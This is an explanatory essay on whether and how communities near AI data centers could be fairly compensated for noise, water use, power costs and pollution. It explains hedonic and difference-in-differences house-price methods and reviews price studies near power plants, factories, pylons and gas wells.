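# Compensating communities for the local harms of AI data centers

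## What neighbors of a data center bear, and what it means to compensate them

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. The United States has more than 5,000 data centers, which used over 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence. Many of these are hyperscale facilities, very large data centers that a cloud or AI company builds for its own work. The Federation estimates that a typical hyperscale facility uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

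People all over the world use what AI data centers produce, but the noise, the exhaust and part of the cost of power fall on people near the site who never signed an agreement to bear them. Some developers now offer money to host communities, the towns, townships and counties where they build. Whether such payments could fairly compensate for the local harms depends on how large the harms are, who bears them and what compensation means, since people in these disputes use the word for several different things.

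### How the harm travels

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporating water removes heat cheaply but uses up the water. Large fans and chillers save water but use more electricity and make more noise. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a Caltech study of what communities want from data centers, stresses that relieving pressure on one local system can add pressure on another. A council that bargains only over water may end up with a louder site.

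Servers also need uninterrupted power, so almost every site keeps diesel generators, which run during blackouts and regular tests. Connecting to the grid can take years, so some developers install their own gas or diesel generation. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a draft law in Memphis that gives a fair list of what a large site may need: backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment, water, and an unusual amount of electricity.

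Noise, light and the bulk of the buildings mostly affect people within a mile or two. Rogelberg (2026), for example, reported that a developer planned and then withdrew a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on some 190 acres. Families across the road would have lived every day with buildings that people ten miles away would hardly have noticed.

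A data center's water use affects people who share its river basin, aquifer or water utility. Even close neighbors are unaffected if their water comes from a different supply. If the data center uses city water, the city's other customers share any shortage and perhaps the cost of new pipes. If it pumps from wells, farms and houses on the same aquifer are at risk.

Electricity costs reach far more people. A utility that builds a line or a substation for a data center may recover part of the expense from all its customers. New demand on a regional grid also pushes up the price in the capacity auction, which pays power suppliers to be available at peak demand, and customers in several states pay that price through their bills. Fortune (2026) quoted Lorraine McAvoy, a North Carolina resident, who asked, "When they make infrastructure improvements, who does that cost go to?" She answered that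 it goes to the utility's customers.

Exhaust is thickest near the stacks, but wind can carry fine particles and the gases that form them across county and state lines. How much pollution a person breathes therefore depends on wind direction as well as distance from the stacks.

Data centers also have a fiscal cost. Many states waive taxes for them, which the Federation of American Scientists calls perhaps the most underappreciated harm of the boom. It says only 11 of the 36 states with such programs disclose which companies benefit. A host county may still collect substantial property tax from the same data center. But the waived taxes and the property tax revenue affect different people, and neither effect has much to do with who lives close enough to hear the fans.

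### Externalities and compensation

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. The company agrees on a price with the landowner, the utility and the server manufacturer, but not with the family across the road. Because it does not have to pay for the sleep the family loses to noise, the company has less reason to buy quieter fans or build farther from houses than it otherwise would.

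The case for compensating households for higher electricity bills is less clear. When new demand pushes up the price of power, suppliers gain the money that households lose, whereas nobody gains the sleep a family loses to a data center's fans. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality, and many of them don't think it calls for a remedy by itself. A family that moves to a growing town bids up other people's rent, for example, but doesn't have to compensate them. Households therefore have a stronger claim when more than higher demand is raising their bills, such as rate rules that make them pay for a power line that only one customer needed.

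Compensation, strictly, is a payment that leaves the person who bears a harm as well off as before. The natural measure is willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which that person would agree to bear the harm. This can be much larger than the most the same person would pay to be rid of it. A retired couple might be able to pay at most $5,000 to silence a row of chillers, yet refuse any offer under $60,000 to live with the noise, because their savings limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Choosing between the two figures means deciding who starts out with a right to quiet, and willingness to accept assumes the couple does. Some people would accept no sum at all, so no payment could fully compensate them.

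The true figure is also hard to find out in practice, because only the couple knows it and they have reason to overstate it. Kassir similarly argues that outside experts can study a town's aquifer or grid but cannot work out from a distance which tradeoffs its residents will accept.

### Harm, profit and consent

People on both sides of a zoning fight tend to confuse compensation with profit sharing and with payment for consent. To see the difference, suppose a hundred households live within earshot of a planned data center, each would accept the hum for $30,000, and the site is worth $200 million more to the developer than the next-best one.

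Compensation is then $3 million, and it should go to those hundred households. A 5 percent share of the developer's gain is $10 million, regardless of how much noise the fans make. The price of consent could be almost anything between $3 million and $200 million, depending on how badly the developer needs this site and whether the town can really refuse. That money goes to whoever holds the veto, usually a council, whose members may all live too far away to hear the fans.

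The Federation of American Scientists separates remedies for harm from a share of the gains in its advice on community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a host community money, works or limits on operation. The remedies include caps on water use and independent air monitoring. The Federation also argues for funds, revenue-sharing and local equity stakes, saying that companies are making fortunes from a community's land, water, roads and power grid. It says that signing an agreement does not oblige a community to support the project.

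Kassir thinks a town should decide what it wants to achieve and what it is afraid of losing before it asks what it can get from a developer. She seems right to the extent that a very large profit share can still leave the hundred households with nothing, and a council considering $10 million may stop asking about the hum.

### Who has a claim, and when a payment is fair

People who owned a house near the site before the plan became public have the clearest claim to compensation. If buyers expect noise, they offer less, so the price falls before the noise begins, which economists call capitalization. Someone who buys afterwards gets the house at a discount, so paying that buyer for the same noise would compensate them twice.

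Renters hear the same fans as homeowners but don't own a home that can lose value. Their rent may drop in time, or they may just bear the cost of moving. Ratepayers, the customers of an electric or water utility, may number in the millions, and each may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Future residents, such as a child who will live beside the site in 2045, cannot sign an agreement in 2026. If the council spends a one-time payment on this year's budget, none of the money will be left for them when they bear the harm.

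A fair payment has to pass four tests:

1. Does it match the harm?
2. Does it reach the people harmed?
3. Does it come from those who cause the harm?
4. Does it leave people free to refuse?

Actual payments often pass one test and fail another. Property tax comes from the company, but it goes to the whole county, so it may do little for the houses nearest the data center. A credit on electricity bills reaches ratepayers but does nothing about noise. It can also be unclear who is paying. Virginia forgoes nearly $1 billion a year in state and local revenue from data centers, according to the Federation. If a company there pays a town out of taxes the state has waived, taxpayers have in effect paid the compensation themselves.

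A community needs more than a public meeting to be free to refuse a data center. Kassir notes that industrial zoning in many places already permits data centers by right, which leaves the council little power to refuse one. Nondisclosure agreements can hide a project's basic facts until the major decisions have been made, and a community's leverage drops sharply once the project is approved. Even a vote against a project may not stop it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later.

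It also matters who can refuse. A town of 20,000 can vote yes over the objections of the hundred households within earshot. If each household has a veto instead, a single holdout can block the project or demand any price. Neither rule is obviously right, but an offer that most of the hundred households would accept is much easier to defend than one that only voters living farther away like.

### The scale of opposition

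Americans' opinions of data centers have worsened quickly. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults from July and August. The share who called data centers mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life had risen from 30 percent in January to 49 percent. The share rose from 38 to 50 percent for home energy costs and from 39 to 54 percent for the environment. Far fewer, 21 percent, thought data centers were mostly bad for local tax revenue.

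Opposition is stronger when polls ask about living near a data center. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), which reports a Gallup poll, found that seven in ten adults opposed an AI data center in their local area, with 48 percent of all adults strongly opposed. In October, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), conducted by PF Global, found that half opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January. Rasmussen Reports put opposition at 57 percent on November 23 in *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Some of the spread probably comes from wording, since "AI data center" and "within three miles" bring different things to mind. None of these figures measures harm, and some people object to AI itself, which compensation for noise would not address.

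Votes on data centers have been more lopsided than polls. In 2026, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centers by November 13, and 46 of the results limited development, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. The towns that voted are not a random sample, because most measures came from citizens' petitions, and people mostly petition when they are angry. In *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, Byrne (2026) counted 31 citizen-petitioned measures among the 38 known in September.

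Counts of canceled projects all show an increase but differ widely on its size. Relae, a climate company that tracks cancellations, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by formal denial and four by zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae estimated that the canceled projects were worth $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

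For the same quarter, Heatmap News estimated about $130 billion, twice as much, in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The $260 billion is its total for the year to the end of September, and it found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled. Trackers have to judge which withdrawals opposition caused. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap thinks its own total is too low. The number of projects is a more reliable measure than the dollar total.

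A third tracker, Data Center Watch, counts delays as well as cancellations, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the other two. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the tracker's count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

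Many governments now act before any developer arrives, usually with a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits. New York declared the first statewide moratorium on July 14, covering facilities of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Most of the bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026).

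That helps explain why the bans have slowed construction so little. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the affected projects one by one and judged that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas were likely to face delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The rest already had permits, lay outside the boundary, or would not break ground until the pause ended. The estimate leaves out a state permit freeze in Texas, which SemiAnalysis's Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), call the biggest single risk to the national buildout. They expect 62 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028. Builders have not started on most of it, so many of the communities that would host it still have time to refuse or bargain.

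## How house prices can reveal a harm, and what they leave out

A community that wants to bargain over compensation needs a rough estimate of the harm in dollars, but residents who expect a check have a reason to exaggerate. House sales are less affected by that incentive because buyers are spending their own money, and those who dislike noise pay less for a noisy house. A hedonic study uses differences in house prices to infer how much people pay to get a feature such as quiet or to avoid one such as noise.

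### The price of a single feature

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, treated a product as a bundle of measurable characteristics and its price as a function of them:

p(z) = p(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

For a house, z₁ might be floor area, z₂ the age of the building and z₃ the quietness of the street. The slope of the function for one feature, with the others held constant, is that feature's implicit price. If one of two otherwise identical houses is a decibel quieter and sells for $1,000 more, the implicit price of that decibel is $1,000. The slope can change with the amount of the feature, because a buyer cannot take houses apart and recombine them, for example to make one quiet house out of two half-quiet ones.

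A buyer who would pay $1,400 to avoid another decibel of noise gains by choosing a quieter house, up to the point where avoiding the next decibel is worth only what it costs. At that point, the slope of the price function equals what the buyer would pay for a small reduction in noise, which is why house prices can be evidence of preferences. According to *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models* (Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues, 2020), this holds only if buyers are fully informed, free to move and able to find houses at every level of quiet.

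Rosen also warned that such prices contain less information than people suppose. Different buyers choose houses at different points along the price function. A researcher can learn from it what slightly more quiet is worth to each buyer at the point they chose, but not how much money any of them would demand to put up with much more noise.

To estimate the function, researchers collect records of individual sales and fit an equation such as:

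ln(price) = a + b·Near + g·Features + error

Near equals 1 for a house within, say, a mile of the data center and 0 for any other house. Features stands for characteristics such as floor area, lot size and age, each with its own coefficient. Because the left side is the logarithm of price, b is roughly the percentage difference in price between houses near the data center and otherwise similar houses farther away. But b also includes the effect of any other differences in the land near the site, and developers like land beside transmission lines and highways, where houses may have been cheap for decades.

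### Near and far, before and after

A difference-in-differences study compares how prices changed near a new facility with how they changed farther away over the same period. The equation gains two terms:

ln(price) = a + b·Near + c·After + d·(Near × After) + g·Features + error

After equals 1 for sales made once the data center is running. Now b absorbs the old gap between the two areas, c absorbs the general rise in prices, and d is the estimated effect of the data center. Here are some invented average prices for otherwise similar houses:

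| Distance from site | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 mile | $300,000 | $315,000 | +5% |
| 2 to 3 miles | $320,000 | $352,000 | +10% |

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the data center, the near houses would also have risen in value by 10 percent, to $330,000. They sold for $315,000, so the estimated loss is $15,000 a house, or 4.5 percent (d is about −0.047). The total is $1.5 million for a hundred houses within earshot. Looking only at the near houses would suggest that the data center had added $15,000 to their value, because that comparison ignores the general rise in prices. Comparing near and far houses using only the later prices would overstate the loss at $37,000, because $20,000 of that gap was there already.

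### Where the comparison can go wrong

The calculation depends on near and far prices following the same path if nothing had been built. Subtracting the earlier price gap accounts for land that was always cheaper, but not for a gap that would have changed anyway. For example, a developer might pick the side of the county where a factory is closing, or the side where suburbs are about to arrive. Researchers therefore check whether prices in the two rings moved together for several years beforehand, and they match each near house with a similar one farther away.

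*Difference-in-Differences Hedonics* (Banzhaf, 2019) describes a design that compares house prices within one mile of a site with prices one to two miles away, both around sites that opened and around sites that did not. The comparison remains valid when openings coincide with local booms or slumps, provided that these affect both areas equally.

A study can also underestimate the loss if it measures the "before" price too late, because prices can fall as soon as the plan becomes public. Suppose the near houses in the example had already dropped from $300,000 to $290,000 on the announcement, and a researcher used $290,000 as the "before" price. The estimated loss would be about 1.3 percent instead of 4.5 percent. Researchers can avoid this by using prices from before the first public news and estimating the effect separately for the announcement, the construction and the years of operation.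 Nondisclosure agreements make the right starting date hard to identify, since some people learn of the plan before it is public.

The data center may also affect house prices in the far ring. If the hum carries two miles, both rings lose value and the comparison misses part of the harm. If buyers who avoid the near ring bid up houses in the far one, the estimate exaggerates the harm. Researchers can leave out a band of houses between the rings and draw the far houses from a wider area, but houses farther away tend to be less like those in the near ring. Furth (2026) argues in *Substitutability in the Demand for Housing over Small Distances* that even homes within 200 meters of each other may be imperfect substitutes, because of preferences, information or moving costs.

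Chen, Mair and Moeltner (2026), in *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets*, tested how well different methods recover a known price change. They took more than a million actual property sales in upstate New York, placed 30 imaginary sites at random, and changed the later sale prices within 3 kilometers of each site by 5 percent on average in the main tests. Limiting the comparison to nearby homes, in a ring only a kilometer wide, could make the estimates much worse.

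Many data centers are going up in places where few homes sell. Suppose 40 houses near a data center sold before it opened and 40 after, and that prices of similar houses typically vary by 25 percent for unrecorded reasons. Even if price changes in the far ring were measured perfectly, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to reliably detect a loss of 4.5 percent. Researchers could therefore report "no significant effect" even if the data center had lowered the value of every nearby house by $15,000.

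Pooling data from many sites helps, though the sites may differ a lot in noise and size. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best machine-learning method, called a causal forest, outperformed ordinary regression only with at least 3,000 affected sales. Their larger samples had around 140 affected properties per site, so a study would need more than twenty such sites to reach 3,000.

A nuisance can also change which homes sell. Guignet (2014), in *To Sell or Not To Sell*, tracked 212,068 single-family homes in three Maryland jurisdictions for eight years. For homes near leaking underground fuel tanks, the chance of selling in a given year fell by about half during cleanup, with the sharpest drop among lower-quality homes. If the cheaper homes stop selling, the average sale price can rise even though every home on the street has lost value.

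Controlling for each house's features removes some of this distortion. Comparing repeat sales of the same house removes more, but leaves even fewer sales to study. Median prices are a poor substitute for data on individual sales. Bishop and colleagues point out that hazardous-waste sites tend to be near the cheapest houses in a neighborhood, so a study of the median house misses much of what a cleanup is worth.

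### When the price drop equals the loss

Even if a researcher has dealt with all of this and $15,000 is the right number, it measures only the change in price, and a household's loss may be larger or smaller.

The simplest case is one data center in a large housing market. Its noise affects too few homes to change the price of quiet homes elsewhere. Buyers can take a noisy house at a discount or a quiet one at the old price, so they are no worse off. The people who already own the noisy houses bear the loss. Guignet shows that an owner who was going to sell anyway, and still does, loses exactly the amount by which the price fell.

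Before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret when the housing market itself changes between the two dates, perhaps because data centers have filled a whole region or because incomes have risen. Researchers are then subtracting a price set in one market from a price set in another. Bishop and colleagues describe the errors that Kuminoff and Pope (2014) found when studying school quality in five American metropolitan areas. Ignoring the change in the market made the estimated value of better schools 75 percent too low, while comparing neighborhoods at a single date made it 94 percent too high.

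Researchers can correct much of this with generalized difference-in-differences, which lets the coefficients on floor area, lot size and other house features differ before and after. For example, if remote work makes large lots more valuable and the houses near the site have large lots, the ordinary method would attribute the gain to the data center. Chen and colleagues found that the generalized regression performed better than the ordinary one in every scenario they tried.

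Banzhaf showed that the repaired estimate measures the price gap, in the market after the opening, between a noisy house and the same house without the noise. For an improvement, such as a cleanup, this gap is a lower bound on the benefit, and in his simulations it was 75 to 92 percent of the true value. For a harm, the price drop is an upper bound on the loss. If a family stays beside the data center when it could have bought an equivalent quiet house for $15,000 more, quiet must be worth less than $15,000 to it. Chen and colleagues consider this convenient for compensation, since a payment equal to the price drop would err in the victims' favor.

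But the loss in that argument is what people would pay to escape the noise, not what they would need to be paid to put up with it. The retired couple beside the chillers could pay $5,000 to escape it but would need $60,000 to put up with it. The price drop of $15,000 is three times the first amount, as the theory allows, but only a quarter of the second.

Owners' plans matter too. In Guignet's analysis, an owner who meant to stay for life but leaves because of the noise would need compensation greater than the fall in the home's price. That owner has to pay for an unwanted move and gives up a home that was worth more to them than its market price, perhaps because a sister lives next door.

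The price drop can also overstate an owner's loss. Someone who planned to sell but decides to stay can lose less than the price drop, at least when the loss is measured by what they would have paid to prevent the harm, because they avoid taking the full loss on a sale. For an owner who would have stayed either way, the price drop could be too high or too low. Most owners are in this last group in any given year, since Guignet notes that only 5 to 9 percent of American homeowning households move annually.

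The drop in house prices near a noisy data center may understate the harm to many existing residents, because the people who buy there tend to be those who mind the noise least. A hundred noisy houses need only a hundred buyers who can tolerate a hum, and a metropolitan area has plenty of them. The discount just has to be large enough to attract the least tolerant of those hundred. The people who lived there before the data center came did not choose their homes knowing about the noise, and some may have chosen the street because it was quiet.

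Prices also leave out harms that buyers don't know about. Bishop and colleagues describe how prices near an airport adjusted after a law made real-estate agents disclose the noise, so some earlier buyers had evidently paid for quiet they did not get. They also cite a survey in which people in more flood-prone areas were more likely to underestimate the risk of flooding. A buyer who views a house on a Saturday afternoon may not hear a generator test, and nobody can see fine particles at the concentrations that matter. Prices can also overstate the harm if buyers fear a data center will be worse than it turns out to be.

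### Gains that can hide a nuisance

A data center may bring tax revenue and jobs along with the noise. Suppose the property tax it pays lets the county cut every homeowner's tax bill by $600 a year. At a 5 percent interest rate, that permanent saving is worth $12,000, and buyers will bid up house prices across the county by about that much.

A study's estimate now depends on where its far ring lies. If the far houses are in the same county, both rings gain $12,000, the gain cancels out, and the estimate is still a loss of $15,000. If the far houses are across the county line, only the near houses gain, and the estimate is a loss of $3,000. A tax cut of $900 a year would turn that loss into a gain of $3,000 without any change in the noise from the fans.

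The same-county comparison measures the nuisance, and the cross-county comparison measures the nuisance and the tax cut together. Both can be useful, but the $3,000 gain comes from the cross-county comparison, so a council can't use it as proof that nobody was harmed.

If a data center raises electricity bills by the same amount in the near and far rings, comparing house prices between them will miss the increase and understate the harm to residents.

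New jobs can hide the effect of noise on house prices even within the near ring, if technicians or construction workers want to live close to work. A developer who hopes to expand may also pay far more for the house next door than any family would, so the price doesn't show what it is like to live there. Researchers commonly exclude purchases by real-estate investment firms, though Bishop and colleagues give a different reason, which is that such houses are more likely to have defects missing from the records.

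County-wide average prices cannot show whether the houses nearest a data center lost value. In a county of 40,000 houses, a loss of $15,000 on each of a hundred houses lowers the average by $37.50, too little for any study to detect. If every house also gains the $12,000 from the tax cut, the average rises by $11,962.50. A study could then correctly report that data centers raise house prices in the county, even though the hundred houses next door each lost a net $3,000.

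### Who bears the loss

People who own homes when the news comes out bear the fall in price whether or not they sell, and the loss can be large relative to a family's wealth. A household with a $330,000 house and a $297,000 mortgage has $33,000 of equity, and a $15,000 drop in price removes almost half of it. The household then has less money for a down payment on a home somewhere quieter.

News about a data center usually arrives in stages. If buyers give a proposal even odds of approval, the price of a house may fall by $7,500 when the developer files the plan and by another $7,500 when the council approves it. An owner who sells between those dates bears the first half of the loss and the buyer bears the second, though the price the buyer paid already reflected the risk of approval. A later expansion that nobody expected would lower the price again, and whoever owned the house then would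 bear that loss. A compensation scheme that pays only the people who own houses on one date will therefore miss some of those who lost money.

Buyers who did not know about the noise are worse off than the theory suggests, because they paid as much as they would have for a quiet house. The earlier owner has passed the loss on to them.

Renters are partly protected. If tenants can easily move, a landlord beside the data center has to charge less to keep them, so the landlord bears much of the loss. At an annual rate of 5 percent, a $15,000 fall in a house's value corresponds to a rent reduction of about $62 a month. A tenant who would accept the noise for a smaller reduction comes out ahead. The landlord's loss does not measure the harm to tenants who would need a larger reduction or who cannot afford to move.

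## House-price studies of power plants and industrial sites

Economists have measured how power plants affect nearby house prices since at least the 1970s. Power plants, factories and power lines resemble data centers in size, noise and heavy electrical equipment, though many also have chimneys or employ many people. House sales near them give a rough idea of how much value homes near a data center might lose and how far from the site the loss might extend.

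### New power plants

In *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents*, Davis (2011) used confidential census records to study American neighborhoods where power plants opened in the 1990s. Home values and rents within two miles of the plants fell by 3 to 7 percent relative to neighborhoods with similar homes and residents. Davis found some evidence of larger falls within one mile and around large plants.

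An earlier draft with the same title, Davis (2008), explains the method at length, and its estimates are slightly lower, at 3 to 5 percent. It covers 60 fossil-fuel plants of at least 100 megawatts, all built on new sites, 52 of which burned gas. Davis compared homes within two miles of each plant with homes two to five miles away, using the 1990 and 2000 censuses.

In 1990, before the plants opened, households within two miles of the sites had lower incomes than those farther away and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Those neighborhoods might already have been declining, so Davis also gave more weight to the distant households that most resembled the nearby ones, and got similar results.

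Home values in the census are owners' guesses at what their houses would sell for, which may be poor if they bought decades ago. Rents should be more accurate, because tenants know what they pay. In the draft, rents fell by 4.4 to 5.5 percent and home values by 2.3 to 3.0 percent, so landlords near the plants apparently had to charge less to keep tenants. The published version also reports modest falls in average income, education and the share of homes that owners lived in, as one would expect if some people who minded the plant left and people looking for cheaper housing replaced them.

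The average plant had about 2,900 homes within two miles, and Davis's draft estimates their combined loss at $14.5 million, or $5,000 a home. This excludes shops, offices and undeveloped land. The draft puts the cost of a large transmission line at $800,000 a mile, so the same money would have bought about 18 miles of line. Moving a plant a mile or two may be much cheaper than compensating its neighbors if the move takes it away from most of them, although the extra line would have neighbors too.

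### Factories that release toxic chemicals

*Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values* (Currie, Davis and colleagues, 2015) studied industrial plants that release toxic chemicals into the air. It matched about 1,600 plant openings and closings in Texas, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Florida with hundreds of thousands of house sales from roughly 1998 to 2005.

The researchers first used air-pollution monitors to find out how far the chemicals traveled. Pollutant levels right beside an operating plant were one standard deviation higher than they would otherwise have been. The difference shrank quickly with distance and disappeared at about a mile. The researchers therefore compared homes within a mile of each plant with homes one to two miles away, which are in the same job market but get little of the pollution.

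House prices within half a mile of a plant fell by 10 to 11 percent after it opened, a total loss of about $4.25 million around the average plant. There was little sign of any loss between half a mile and a mile away.

The paper also gives a much smaller estimate of 2 to 3 percent within half a mile. This estimate compares the years when a plant was operating with the years before it opened and after it closed combined. Prices stayed low after closure, so including those years makes an operating plant look less harmful. A community deciding whether to accept a new plant should use the estimate of 10 to 11 percent.

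House prices did not reflect all of the harm to health. Low birthweight became about 3 percent more common within a mile of an operating plant. The increase was similar within half a mile and between half a mile and a mile, but house prices fell only within half a mile. If the plants had paid households for lost house value, families in the outer area would have received almost nothing, though their babies seem to have faced the same added risk.

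The price loss also did not vary much with the amount or toxicity of a plant's emissions. Currie and colleagues suggest that residents may not know how dangerous the chemicals are, since there is little scientific evidence about many of them.

### Power lines, gas wells, waste sites and warehouses

A large data center may need a new high-voltage line, which can run past homes miles from the site. Tang and Gibbons (2024), in *Are friends electric?*, compared house-price changes near new overhead lines in Britain with those in similar neighborhoods farther away. New pylons lowered prices by 3.9 percent for homes up to 1,500 meters away.

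In an earlier version of the study, described on an LSE blog, homes within 300 meters of a pylon sold for 10 percent less than homes more than 1.5 kilometers away. The average loss within 1.2 kilometers was about £7,800 a household in 2023 prices. Pylons emit no smoke, so the loss probably comes from the view, the hum and worries about electromagnetic fields.

Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins (2012), in *Shale Gas Development and Property Values*, estimated that the risk to groundwater from shale gas drilling lowered the prices of groundwater-dependent homes near wells by up to 24 percent. They studied Washington County, Pennsylvania, where some homes have piped water and others depend on groundwater. For each group, they estimated how drilling changed prices near wells relative to prices farther away. They then subtracted one result from the other to remove effects that both groups share,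 such as truck traffic.

*The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) used data from across Pennsylvania and again found large losses for homes that depended on groundwater. Homes with piped water gained slightly, which the researchers attribute to payments from gas companies for drilling rights. A review by the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF, 2017) puts the gain at up to 3.4 percent. According to the review, almost none of the studies could identify which homeowners owned the gas rights, so they may underestimate the losses of homes that depend on groundwater. Payments to whoever owns a house near a data center could also hide a loss from later price studies, as a tax cut can.

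Home prices near hazardous waste sites can fall because of contamination or because people dislike living beside that kind of property. *Disentangling property value impacts of environmental contamination from locally undesirable land uses* (Taylor, Phaneuf and Liu, 2016) separates the two effects by also estimating how uncontaminated commercial properties affect nearby home prices. Most data centers are more like the uncontaminated properties, so studies that combine the two effects may overstate how much a data center would lower nearby home prices.

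The estimated effect of cleanups on house prices depends on how far from the site researchers measure. Davis's draft cites work by Greenstone and Gallagher on homes within two miles of hazardous waste cleanups, with estimates ranging from a 0.8 percent fall to a 1.8 percent rise. Cassidy and colleagues found significant gains, but only close to the cleaned-up land and mostly among cheaper homes, so a two-mile average could easily miss them.

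Of the facilities in this section, warehouses may look the most like data centers, since both are often huge buildings with few windows. *The Effects of Industrial Real Estate on Residential Real Estate Prices* compares 31 counties that have Amazon fulfillment centers with 115 surrounding counties and finds no change in house prices from having one. But a county average is weak evidence about the prices of homes next to a warehouse.

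### Whether prices recover when a plant closes

House prices around the toxic factories barely recovered after the factories closed. Prices within half a mile rose by less than 2 percent, which Currie and colleagues could not distinguish from no change. They suggest that the site may still be ugly, or that buyers may worry about contamination or expect the plant to reopen. If house prices near data centers also fail to recover after a closure, paying neighbors only while the data center is running would not be enough.

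House prices near some power plants have recovered. Rivera and Loveridge (2022), in *Coal-to-gas fuel switching and its effects on housing prices*, found that shutting the coal units at American power stations that switched to gas raised property values within a mile by 12 to 20 percent. Deng, Hernandez and Xu (2020), in *When power plants leave town*, found that new apartments within five kilometers of two large power plants rose in price by 12 to 14 percent after the plants left a Chinese city.

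*The Coal Transition and Its Implications for Health and Housing Values* (Fraenkel, Graff Zivin and Krumholz, 2024) found that health improved within 30 miles of American coal units that closed. House values rose only within 15 miles, and only when the plant retired all its units. The factories also affected health over a wider area than they affected house prices.

In Germany, coal closures lowered nearby house prices. *The Capitalization of Coal Phase-Outs into Residential Property Values* (Bruns and Thomsen 2026) analyzed about 163,000 house listings near 18 coal plants. After a plant closed some or all of its coal units, asking prices within two kilometers fell by 8.2 percent, or about €39,000 a house, relative to homes three to eight kilometers away. The fall was 14.9 percent near plants that burned lignite, a soft coal dug from mines beside the plant, and 4.1 percent near those that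 burned hard coal.

Another German study, *Local costs and benefits of power installations*, found lower house prices both after coal plants opened and after they closed. *Is There a Local Green Dividend* (2024) cites research in which house values also fell near the nuclear plants that Germany closed after the Fukushima disaster.

Bruns and Thomsen mainly blame the local economy. Within five kilometers of the closed plants, employment fell by 3.4 percent and population by 3.1 percent. Fine-particle pollution fell by only 2.8 percent, which they calculate would raise house prices by 1 percent at most.

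Lost jobs are a plausible explanation, but homes three to eight kilometers away belong to much the same job market. Job losses can therefore explain the result only if they hurt the closest neighborhoods most, perhaps because many of the workers lived there. A derelict plant next door might also have lowered prices.

It is also unclear why switching from coal to gas raised house prices so much in the United States when Bruns and Thomsen found no significant change in Germany. German coal plants already had fairly modern filters, so their neighbors may have had less to gain from the switch.

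The table brings the main estimates together. A minus sign means that nearby homes lost value relative to the comparison homes.

| Facility and event | Distance | Price change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power plant opens | Within 2 miles | −3% to −7% | Davis |
| US toxic factory opens | Within 0.5 mile | −10% to −11% | Currie and colleagues |
| US toxic factory closes | Within 0.5 mile | Less than +2%, not significant | Currie and colleagues |
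| British pylons go up | Within 1,500 m (0.9 mile) | −3.9% | Tang and Gibbons |
| Shale gas risk to groundwater, one Pennsylvania county | Near wells | Up to −24% | Muehlenbachs and colleagues |
| Shale gas well, homes with piped water | Near wells | Up to +3.4% | RFF |
| US hazardous waste cleanup | Within 2 miles | −0.8% to +1.8% | Greenstone and Gallagher, in Davis's draft |
| Amazon warehouse | Whole county | No change | *The Effects of Industrial Real Estate* |
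| US coal units shut in a switch to gas | Within 1 mile | +12% to +20% | Rivera and Loveridge |
| Two Chinese power plants move away | Within 5 km (3 miles) | +12% to +14% | Deng and colleagues |
| German coal units close | Within 2 km (1.2 miles) | −8.2% | Bruns and Thomsen |

### Why some losses are larger than others

The percentages are hard to compare because they are averages over areas of different sizes. A circle with a two-mile radius covers 16 times the area of one with a half-mile radius. If houses were spread evenly, an 11 percent loss that stopped at half a mile would average about 0.7 percent over two miles. Davis's 3 to 7 percent over two miles therefore implies a much larger total loss than the 11 percent around the toxic factories.

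Losses generally shrink with distance, but at different rates. In Davis's draft, home values were 3 to 4 percent lower out to two miles, and the effect disappeared between three and four miles. The loss near pylons was much larger, at 10 percent within 300 meters.

Larger plants seem to reduce home values more. In Davis's draft, values fell by 5.5 percent near plants with more than 275 megawatts of capacity and by 1.2 percent near smaller ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published version also reports a larger decline near larger plants.

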